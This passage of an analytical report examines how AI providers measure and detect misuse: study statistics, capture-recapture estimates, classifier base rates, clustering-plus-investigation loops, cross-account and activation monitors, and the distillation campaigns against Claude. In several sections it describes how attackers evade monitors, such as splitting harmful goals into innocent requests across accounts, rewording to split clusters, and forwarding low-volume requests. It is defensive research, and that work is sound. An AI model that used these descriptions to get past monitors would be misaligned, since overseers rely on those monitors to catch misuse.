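| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the top row as "writing malware". The examples that Guru and colleagues give are broader, and include tools for managing accounts automatically and for avoiding browser fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise a device. Spammers use such tools too, so "malware or similar tools" would be a safer description. The study also gives a figure of 69% for the wider category of developing any attack capability.

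The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so neither figure means that two thirds of hackers use AI to write malware. Percentages within the study also depend on whether accounts or observations are counted. Lateral movement, which means moving through a network, appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations.

Uneven detection could distort the comparison between rows. If Anthropic caught half of the accounts that developed malware but only 5% of those that used Claude for lateral movement, it would count ten times as many malware developers even if the two groups were the same size. The study found about that ratio. Outsiders can't tell whether the detection rates differ that much, and Anthropic may not know either.

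The requirement for detail probably also raised the share of accounts that had misused Claude Code, which was about 80%. A long Claude Code session can record many commands and their results, while a short chat about a phishing email leaves much less to summarise. The study also treats each account as one actor, so a hacker could count 29 times by rotating through 29 accounts, as the person behind the Bangladeshi fake news did.

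Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used 11 months of the same data to measure how unusual the techniques were. The median technique for AI-assisted malware already had 55 known examples of malware that used it. Less than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with at most one known example. This is decent evidence that most of these attackers used AI for familiar work. However, every observation had to fit an existing entry in the catalogue, so a new technique would be recorded under the most similar entry or left out.

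### A rise from low risk to medium

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. They added the ratings instead so that someone who had built working malware would count as a concern even without a known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

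Between the first and second six months, the share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. More than half of the accounts in the later period were medium risk, which leaves at most about 6% for the high and critical categories together. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) cites Verizon's full report, in which less than 1% of 793 actors were in the top two categories. Most of the rise was therefore a move from low to medium.

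A small change in scores could have produced the rise. About a third of accounts scored above the border between low and medium in one period and over half did in the next, so the border must lie near the middle of the scores. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would explain the whole rise.

The techniques changed only a little, and the median account used 16 in both periods. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a compromised system) rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya took the fall as a sign that attackers had moved on to more significant uses. That may be right, but phishers could also have switched to other models or become harder to catch.

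One of the study's key findings is that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. That is very likely true, but the study's evidence is percentages of a selected group, which can't show that the number grew. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher risk scores. Better models may have contributed too, because the score includes how much Claude helped. An attacker who made the same requests to a more capable model would get a higher score and would actually be more dangerous.

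### Orchestration and skill

Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Orchestration here means building software around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack and choose its next steps with little human input.

Anthropic's evidence that skill is a poor guide to risk is fairly good. It removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing skill with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining score. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques an attacker used was no more informative, and it varied little with skill. Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of the attack was a somewhat better guide, as the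 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest.

There is much less evidence about orchestration. ATT&CK has no entry for it, so the study has no count of the accounts that did it. The main evidence is one case, the Chinese state-linked campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. So counting techniques can badly underrate an attacker, but one case can't show that, across hundreds of accounts, orchestration predicts danger better than skill does.

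Attackers who let Claude run an operation will also tend to score high because the score includes the model's contribution. In a fairer test, analysts would rate every account for skill and orchestration without seeing its score, then check which rating better predicts an outcome the score doesn't include, such as how many organisations the attacker broke into.

The sample may also understate the link between skill and danger if the most skilled people are missing from it. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

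### Research at state institutions

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity tied to adversarial state institutions. It selected users by who they were, so the roughly 35 research efforts it found include a lot of ordinary civilian science. Some of the others had notable potential for both benefit and harm. A search like this can produce a rate of worrying efforts within the group it covers. If seven of the 35 were worrying, for example, the rate would be 20%, but Anthropic didn't report how many were.

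The annual number of projects depends on how long each one used Claude, so multiplying the monthly count of 35 by 12 would give a poor estimate. If each project used Claude for only a day or two, 35 in a month would mean about 420 in a year. If each used it for a full year, the annual total would be only about 65, because most projects active in one month would still be active in the next. Either total would leave out scientists whom Anthropic couldn't link to an institution, such as those who used Claude through a reseller.

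### Scam-spotting and scam-making

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than to carry them out. It didn't explain how it made the estimate, and its investigator Jack Stubbs described the same ratio in different units. In *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from the previous month, he estimated that three people protect themselves for each attempt by a scammer. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025) reports that he later compared scam-detection interactions with attempts by scammers.

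The ratio of messages could be very different from the ratio of people. The newsletter put scam checks at about 15 million messages a month. If three million people sent five of these messages each, and 10,000 scammers sent 500 messages each, there would be three times as many messages about spotting scams as about committing them, but 300 times as many people spotting them.

Scam checks are also easier to count than scammers' requests. Someone who asks whether a text message is a scam has stated their purpose, while a scammer who wants a translation usually hasn't. If OpenAI's count included 90% of the scam checks and 30% of the scammers' requests, a true ratio of one to one would appear as three to one. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a lot of people use ChatGPT to protect themselves, but it is too vague to show how common fraud is on the service. OpenAI could fix that by publishing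 both counts, their units and an estimate of how many cases each count misses.

### Estimating how many operations nobody found

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. This method is called capture-recapture, and a provider could try it with operations. In an invented example, investigators find 40 operations in a year, clustering finds 30, and six are on both lists. Clustering therefore found six of the 40 operations that investigators knew about, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all operations, there must be 200 of them. The general formula, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies to two lists of deaths, is

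N = A × B ÷ M

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of operations on both. Here, 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200. The lists contain 64 different operations between them, so 136 would remain undiscovered.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches. It would be 300 with four matches instead of six, and 150 with eight. A common correction for small counts lowers the original estimate to about 181, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80 to 280. Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement, because one cluster of similar conversations may contain the work of several unrelated operators. The two lists also have to cover the same period, because operations start and stop.

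A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two methods work independently and that every operation is equally easy to find. Investigators and clustering tend to find different kinds of operations. The next table shows how 100 operations could produce the same three numbers.

| | Tailored operations | Repetitive operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
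| Found by investigators | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by clustering | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| On both lists, on average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The formula still gives 200, twice the true number. The overlap is small because the methods are good at finding different types of operation, but a large undiscovered population would produce the same small overlap. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the correct figure of 50 for each. A provider should therefore split its lists by type of operation if it can, though with two or three matches per type, the results would be very rough.

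Cooperation between the teams causes the opposite error. Suppose the clustering team gives the investigators 12 of the operations that only it had found, and the investigators confirm them and add them to their list. That list grows to 52 and the overlap to 18, so the estimate falls to about 87, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured" because one source passed them to another.

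Some operations can't appear on either list, such as those run entirely under a zero data retention contract. Capture-recapture doesn't estimate these at all.

Adding a third list, such as tips from outsiders, lets analysts check for some kinds of dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. But three lists can still leave a lot of uncertainty. Jones and colleagues used lists of problem drug users in England from treatment services, arrests and probation, with 192,551 people in total. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, and their estimates of the true number ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Analysts following the usual rules for choosing a model would have selected the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible.

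*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method by estimating the number of actions an AI agent took from three incomplete logs, when the true number was known. When records disappeared at random, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher among actions that one of the logs couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider. Theodoro concluded that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the logs work, because the estimate won't reveal a problem. A provider would also have to check these conditions, so it would need to record how it found each operation and whether one team had tipped off another.

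No AI company appears to publish how many cases were caught by more than one of its detection methods. Guru and colleagues didn't report how many of the 832 accounts were found by automated safeguards, by investigations or by both. The closest public example is an overlap between companies rather than methods. OpenAI caught an influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic caught the same one the following year. Companies also send each other tips, so a count of such overlaps would include cases that one company found through another's tip.

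Publishing the overlap would be useful even if nobody trusted the estimated total. In the invented example, investigators had missed 24 of the 30 operations that clustering found, and that count doesn't depend on any assumption about undiscovered operations.

### When the number of detections rises

The enforcement figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub web page include a striking rise. The table combines the totals from Anthropic (2025), published that February, with those from Anthropic's August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates.

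| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 (4%) |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (3%) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3%) |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, but misuse almost certainly didn't rise that much. The totals cover every kind of violation, and a single reseller with software that opens accounts automatically could add thousands of bans. Anthropic may also have changed its grounds for bans. In August 2025, it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but in later updates it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes, although it may instead have become more willing to reverse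 its decisions. The 832 accounts are an unusual part of these totals, equal to less than 0.06% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

Leaving false alarms aside, the number of accounts a provider catches is

active accounts × share that misuse the model × recall

so an increase in any of the three raises it. Consider a provider that catches 100 fraudulent accounts in January and 240 in June. Over the same months, its active accounts grow from 1 million to 1.5 million, and a new detector raises its recall from 40% to 64%. The real number of fraudulent accounts has gone from 250 to 375, which is 250 per million both times. Detections have more than doubled while the rate of fraud has stayed the same.

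The provider knows how many active accounts it has, so it can easily adjust for growth. To separate better detection from more misuse, it could keep the old detector running alongside the new one for a few months. In this example, the old detector would catch 150 accounts in June, or 100 per million, the same rate as in January. If it caught 200 per million, fraud would probably have increased. The comparison becomes less reliable over time because operators learn to avoid the old detector, which lowers its recall.

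Running the new detector on January's conversations would avoid that problem, but a 30-day limit on keeping conversations would rule that out by March. Another option is to create test accounts that imitate known frauds and see how many each detector catches. This measures recall directly, but only for frauds that the testers thought to imitate.

Repeating the random check of unflagged conversations every few months, with the same instructions, probably gives the best evidence of changes in the kinds of misuse that a single conversation can reveal. If the provider switches to a new model to read the conversations, it should have both the old and new models read one of the samples. Otherwise, it could mistake a stricter model for a rise in misuse.

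## Combining clustering with investigation

A suspicious cluster is only a lead until an analyst investigates it. Analysts can then use their findings to search other users' conversations, so a provider can run the two methods as a loop. Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of this loop, but neither appears to have published a full procedure.

### From a cluster to a case

Suppose a weekly safety run produces a cluster of 200 requests for short, positive reviews of a kitchen appliance. Each request looks harmless, but the cluster stands out for its unusually high number of conversations per account.

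If the account records show a second sign of abuse, such as a shared payment card, an authorised reviewer reads a few of the conversations. If one of them contains the client's brief, the reviewer starts a case and gives it to a named analyst. If all the conversations seem to come from ordinary shoppers, the reviewer should record that so that nobody opens the same cluster again a week later.

Clustering can then help the analyst find accounts that the first cluster missed. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated groups of accounts that worked together to copy a model. Given 30% of a group's accounts, software found 96% to 100% of the group by looking for other accounts whose requests had shifted in the same direction. The test was generous, because the software was given the size of the group and the thresholds were idealised. It is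 still unusually direct evidence that investigators and clustering can find more together than separately.

Starting without any known accounts was much harder. In those tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts the software listed belonged to the group, but it found only 12% to 31% of the group's members. At best, such a list would give an analyst just enough confirmed accounts to begin a search from known accounts, which was more successful.

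### From a case to a search of all traffic

When the case closes, the analyst writes down what the accounts had in common. In the blender review case, they shared indicators such as the payment card, and behaviour such as asking for ten reviews of one product under invented customer names. The behaviour is more useful for spotting a new kind of misuse because searching for it may find other firms doing the same thing, while searching for the card will find only this firm. However, the behaviour search will also match some honest customers.

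The analyst should test the behavioural signature before anyone relies on it. The analyst could write it using fifteen of the twenty accounts and test it on the other five. Testing it on the same fifteen would show very little, because the analyst wrote it to fit them. Suppose the signature matches four of the five, and also 30 of a million random conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a week, it would produce about 300 matches a week, which one person could review.

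The first search should cover all the conversations the provider still holds, since the operation may have started before the case was opened. Clustering the matches can then help separate different operators who happen to behave alike. Reviewers should treat each match as a lead. The provider should let the signature block requests automatically only after reviewers have confirmed nearly all of its matches for several weeks.

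Some cases justify a broader detector. Anthropic (2025) banned someone who seemed unable to write working malware without Claude, then added new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. A detector like that can catch people unconnected to the original case. But security researchers also upload malware to study it, so a person needs to check what the detector flags.

### Why several stages are needed

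Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of ten million conversations, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Raising the recall to 100% would hardly help, because it would add ten correct flags to 10,000 wrong ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

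At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to review all of them. Suppose a slower model first rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 malicious and about 100 harmless conversations, which a person could read in 15 hours. But the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 malicious conversations, up from ten with the first stage alone.

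This calculation assumes that the second model rarely repeats the first one's mistakes. If both tend to mistake network administrators for hackers, the second might keep 10% of the false alarms, and only about one in 13 conversations it passed on would be malicious. Giving the second model different evidence, such as what other accounts are doing, should make shared mistakes less likely.

Clusters can provide that evidence. Grouping ten million conversations into clusters of 100 gives 100,000 clusters, so 10,000 false alarms would average one for every ten clusters. If the false alarms were scattered at random, the chance that even one cluster would get five or more would be less than 1%. Five flags in one cluster would therefore deserve attention even if each flag were weak evidence by itself. In practice, false alarms concentrate in certain topics, so the provider should compare each cluster's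 flag count with the usual count for clusters on that topic.

### Adding up weak signals across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines weak signals while conversations are still going on. A language model first scores how suspicious each request and the conversation so far are, from 0 to 1. Software turns the same text into an embedding and compares it with the centres of clusters held in memory. If no centre is similar enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest existing ones.

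Clio regroups a whole sample every time it runs, and doing that for each new request would be too slow and expensive. This monitor instead compares each request with a limited number of existing cluster centres, which is much faster and lets it keep up with live traffic.

Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, with duplicates removed. The monitor adds up the few highest scores. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the individual scores exceed a minimum, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. The same check happens when a single request scores high, but not quite high enough to be refused outright. The model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

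For example, a provider might refuse any request that scores above 0.8 and review any cluster whose top four scores add up to more than 1.5. If four accounts each sent a request that scored 0.4, the provider would refuse none of them. But if those requests were in the same cluster, their scores would total 1.6, so the provider would review the cluster.

The second model runs rarely, so a provider could afford a stronger one. Brown and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for both jobs, so their improvement came from showing the model more evidence.

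The test simulated attackers who split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking tasks and spread them over separate accounts. It mixed 50 of these attacks into recordings of harmless coding and web-browsing sessions, and was repeated five times with different harmless sessions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
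|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Combines accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Combines accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

At a looser setting with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor refused 9.0% of harmless conversations when catching the same share of attacks. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

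Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor. At the looser setting, even its slow detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37. But they counted missed attacks at their full length, so some of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

They found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly because its rows use different false positive rates, but it is expected. With more harmless requests in each cluster, a few are likely to score fairly high by chance and can push the total over the threshold.

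Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If a monitor refused 1.5% of ten million harmless conversations, it would interrupt 150,000. Conversations about recipes and homework should cause fewer false alarms than the coding sessions in this test, and the test policy deliberately treated all hacking exercises as forbidden. Even so, a provider would need much stricter thresholds, which would also lower recall. At first, it would probably be better to use the monitor to rank leads than to refuse requests.

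The monitor also depends on each request looking at least slightly suspicious. If every request for a blender review scores 0.02, no group of four will reach 1.5. Catching that firm would take a different signal, such as many new accounts asking about the same product.

Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it and exposed two problems. Changes in wording could split one attack between neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by assigning each request to several related clusters and limiting which requests the second model reads. The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor became better at catching people who try to get around a model's safeguards. These people tend to reuse their attempts on new accounts, so detection improved as related attempts accumulated.

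### Better scores for single conversations

Brown and colleagues' design still starts by scoring one conversation at a time, so better scores would improve every later step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, while in others the harmful instruction came from an outside source, such as an email the agent read.

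Most of the monitors caught 78% to 96% of the split requests when they could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, but their timing was much worse. The benchmark gives credit for a first flag only if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the goal. The best monitor met this condition in only 50% of the split-request transcripts. The monitors missed the window mostly by flagging too early.

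An early flag is a serious problem if it stops someone's work, but a much smaller one if it only directs a reviewer to a transcript. Most monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Those flags would be annoying in an automatic blocking system, but an investigator might want to know that somebody keeps trying.

The monitor's performance also depended on what it judged. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation did well on split requests but barely better than chance on instructions from outside. A version that judged the agent's actions did well on both. Providers that use agents should therefore score what the agent does as well as what the user asks for.

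These results probably overstate how well the monitors perform. A single model wrote all the agents' responses, and other models labelled where the harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The allowed false positive rate of 10% is also 100 times the rate in the base-rate example. Because each transcript covers one conversation, the benchmark can't measure how well a monitor links accounts.

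A newer approach monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word fragment. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the activations of Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The classifier reuses calculations Beam has already done, so it can give a new score for every fragment without running a second large model.

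The thresholds were set so that each monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. On the test set, the activation monitor caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3. The activation monitor also flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations, slightly above the intended limit. Running it on an additional graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

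The comparison gives the activation monitor an advantage, though, because Alfano and colleagues trained it on over a million segments labelled by the same automated process as the test set. Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On isolated requests, all three text monitors in the study did better than the activation monitor at low false positive rates. The activation monitor therefore seems most useful for long agent sessions, where running a text monitor repeatedly takes a lot of compute.

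The monitor also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, or 0.09% at a stricter setting. The second rate is very good and close to the 0.1% in the base-rate example. But if one session in 100,000 were malicious, about 99 in every 100 flags would still be wrong. It would be sensible to run the activation monitor on every session, use a text monitor to check the flagged ones, and then look for links between the accounts that remain.

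### Summaries for the people who review

A reviewer can't read every step of a long agent session. Sumers and colleagues built a tool at Anthropic that condenses each exchange into a short summary, so a report on one user can draw on hundreds of exchanges. The report describes the kinds of use, assigns a level of harm, and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions.

Anthropic's reviewers started with the report. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model cites exchanges that support its report, and these may not be typical of what the user did.

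Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Reports on individual users were harder to check. Reviewers found them highly reliable, but the checks started from worrying reports, so they can't show how often the tool wrote a reassuring report about someone misusing the model. A provider could estimate that by taking a random sample of reassuring reports and having reviewers read a few of the exchanges behind each one.

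The tool can detect some misuse that nobody listed in advance. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them. Apart from activity by known testers, however, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam, so their experience is little evidence of how well the tool would work against a skilled attacker.

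Summarising one user at a time would produce twenty separate, harmless-looking reports about the blender reviews. A provider could instead run the tool on all the accounts in a suspicious cluster and ask what they have in common. Its reviewers would then have a readable summary of the possible operation before opening any conversations.

### Tracing the campaigns to copy Claude

The distillation campaigns of 2026 show how patterns across many accounts can reveal which organisation is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models.

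One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers write prompts like that, but Anthropic saw variations of this one tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic didn't say whether it used Clio in this case.

Investigators couldn't tell from the text of the prompts who was behind them, so they turned to account records. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and investigators used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

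That last clue is weak by itself, because many ordinary developers try a new model on its release day. The links to individual staff are much stronger evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, three US agencies later named all three companies, along with three others. This is some further evidence, although the agencies presumably relied partly on the AI companies' records.

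A daily limit on requests per account might have caught the accounts in Alibaba's campaign but would have missed those Moonshot used to secretly forward its customers' requests to Claude. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, which could mean over 800 per account. Moonshot sent only about six a day per account.

Searching the text wouldn't have helped much with Moonshot either, because real customers had written the requests. Khilar argues that if forwarded requests are statistically identical to ordinary ones, no monitor that sees only the requests can tell them apart. In that case, the evidence has to come from links between accounts.

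Even distinctive text doesn't prove that anyone is copying the model. In Khilar's simulations, harmless groups that ran a standard maths test through three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as a real copying campaign did. A company comparing models before buying one could look the same. An analyst can settle the question by finding out who the customer is, or by asking them.

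Khilar's monitor caught simple copying campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, when the copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts it watched. When they made up 2.5% or less, no version was both reliable and accurate. On a large service the share would normally be far smaller, so a provider should first use payment and network records to narrow the search to suspicious groups of accounts.

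Anthropic now tries to attribute such accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense when an organisation has thousands of replacement accounts. However, DeepSeek and Xiaomi also sent requests through some of the accounts Alibaba used, because all three bought access through the same resellers. Analysts therefore have to attribute the requests as well as the accounts, or they may blame one company for another's work.

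### What goes wrong

Too many leads can overwhelm the reviewers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists about 63,000 bans a day for the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day, so people can't be examining most of these accounts individually. The clearest sign of overload is that the oldest unopened lead keeps getting older. Another is that reviewers spend less and less time on each case and agree with the software almost every time. Adding a few cases with known answers to the queue would show whether they are still reading carefully. If they aren't, the provider should raise the thresholds for less harmful kinds of misuse, such as spam, so that reviewers reach the serious leads sooner.

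Signatures become outdated. When one stops producing matches, the operation may have ended or changed its habits. If the operation's fake accounts are still posting, it has probably changed its habits. A signature can also start to match too much ordinary use. In Khilar's tests, thresholds set to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks raised one in 12% of later weeks, because ordinary use had changed. Each signature should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which someone has to retest it on recent traffic.

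Automatically banning accounts because they belong to a cluster would punish people for resembling someone else. At the 3% error rate that Tamkin and colleagues measured, banning everyone in 100 clusters of 100 accounts could cut off about 300 people for requests they never made. Many of the people correctly placed in a cluster might also be innocent, like the shoppers who wanted help with a review. The provider should record which cluster or signature led to each ban, so that a sudden rise in successful appeals from one batch would reveal the problem. Many people never appeal, so reviewers should also recheck a random sample from each batch.

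Some clusters never become anyone's responsibility. The team that runs the clustering may assume that investigators are looking at a cluster, while the investigators wait for someone to send it to them. This is especially likely when misuse crosses team boundaries, as with the Poipet scam network. A cluster that keeps reappearing in weekly runs with no recorded decision is a sign of this problem. Every cluster that a reviewer marks as suspicious should get a named owner and a date by which that person must open a case, dismiss the cluster or explain the delay.

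### Dividing staff time

A new team has no record of what each method finds, so it will partly have to guess how to divide its time at first. It could reasonably start with 70% on tips, classifier alerts and links from earlier cases, 20% on clusters, and 10% on random checks of conversations that nothing flagged. The first group gets the most time because tips have led to many of the published cases. A provider with few outside contacts might do better spending more time on clusters.

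The team should then record the hours spent on each lead and count them under the method that produced it. If an analyst spends 40 hours on a case that began with a cluster, those hours count under clustering. Otherwise, clustering will seem to take far less time than it does, because most of the work will be counted elsewhere. The next table gives an invented example for a team that had 1,000 hours in a quarter and spent 100 of them on random checks.

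| Source of leads | Hours | Operations confirmed | Found only by this source | Hours per operation found only by this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, alerts and earlier cases | 700 | 12 | 10 | 70 |
| Clusters | 200 | 6 | 4 | 50 |

On average, reviewers spend fewer hours per operation found when they work from clusters, but the team needs to know how many more operations a few extra hours would uncover. Reviewers open the most promising clusters first, so they may find less in later hours. If they found nothing in their last 50 hours on clusters but one more operation in their last 50 hours on other leads, moving time to clusters would probably reduce the total number of operations found.

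Finding one operation in 50 hours could also be luck. The team should combine results from several quarters before drawing conclusions, and move no more than about a tenth of its hours at a time. It should decide in advance how much each kind of harm counts, because a network of spam accounts shouldn't count as much as an extortion campaign against hospitals.

Whatever the table shows, specialists should investigate alerts about people seeking help with biological weapons, even if most turn out to be harmless, because one person's requests may never form a cluster. A provider should also temporarily shift more time to examining clusters when it releases a model with a new ability, because outsiders will have had little chance to notice how people misuse it.
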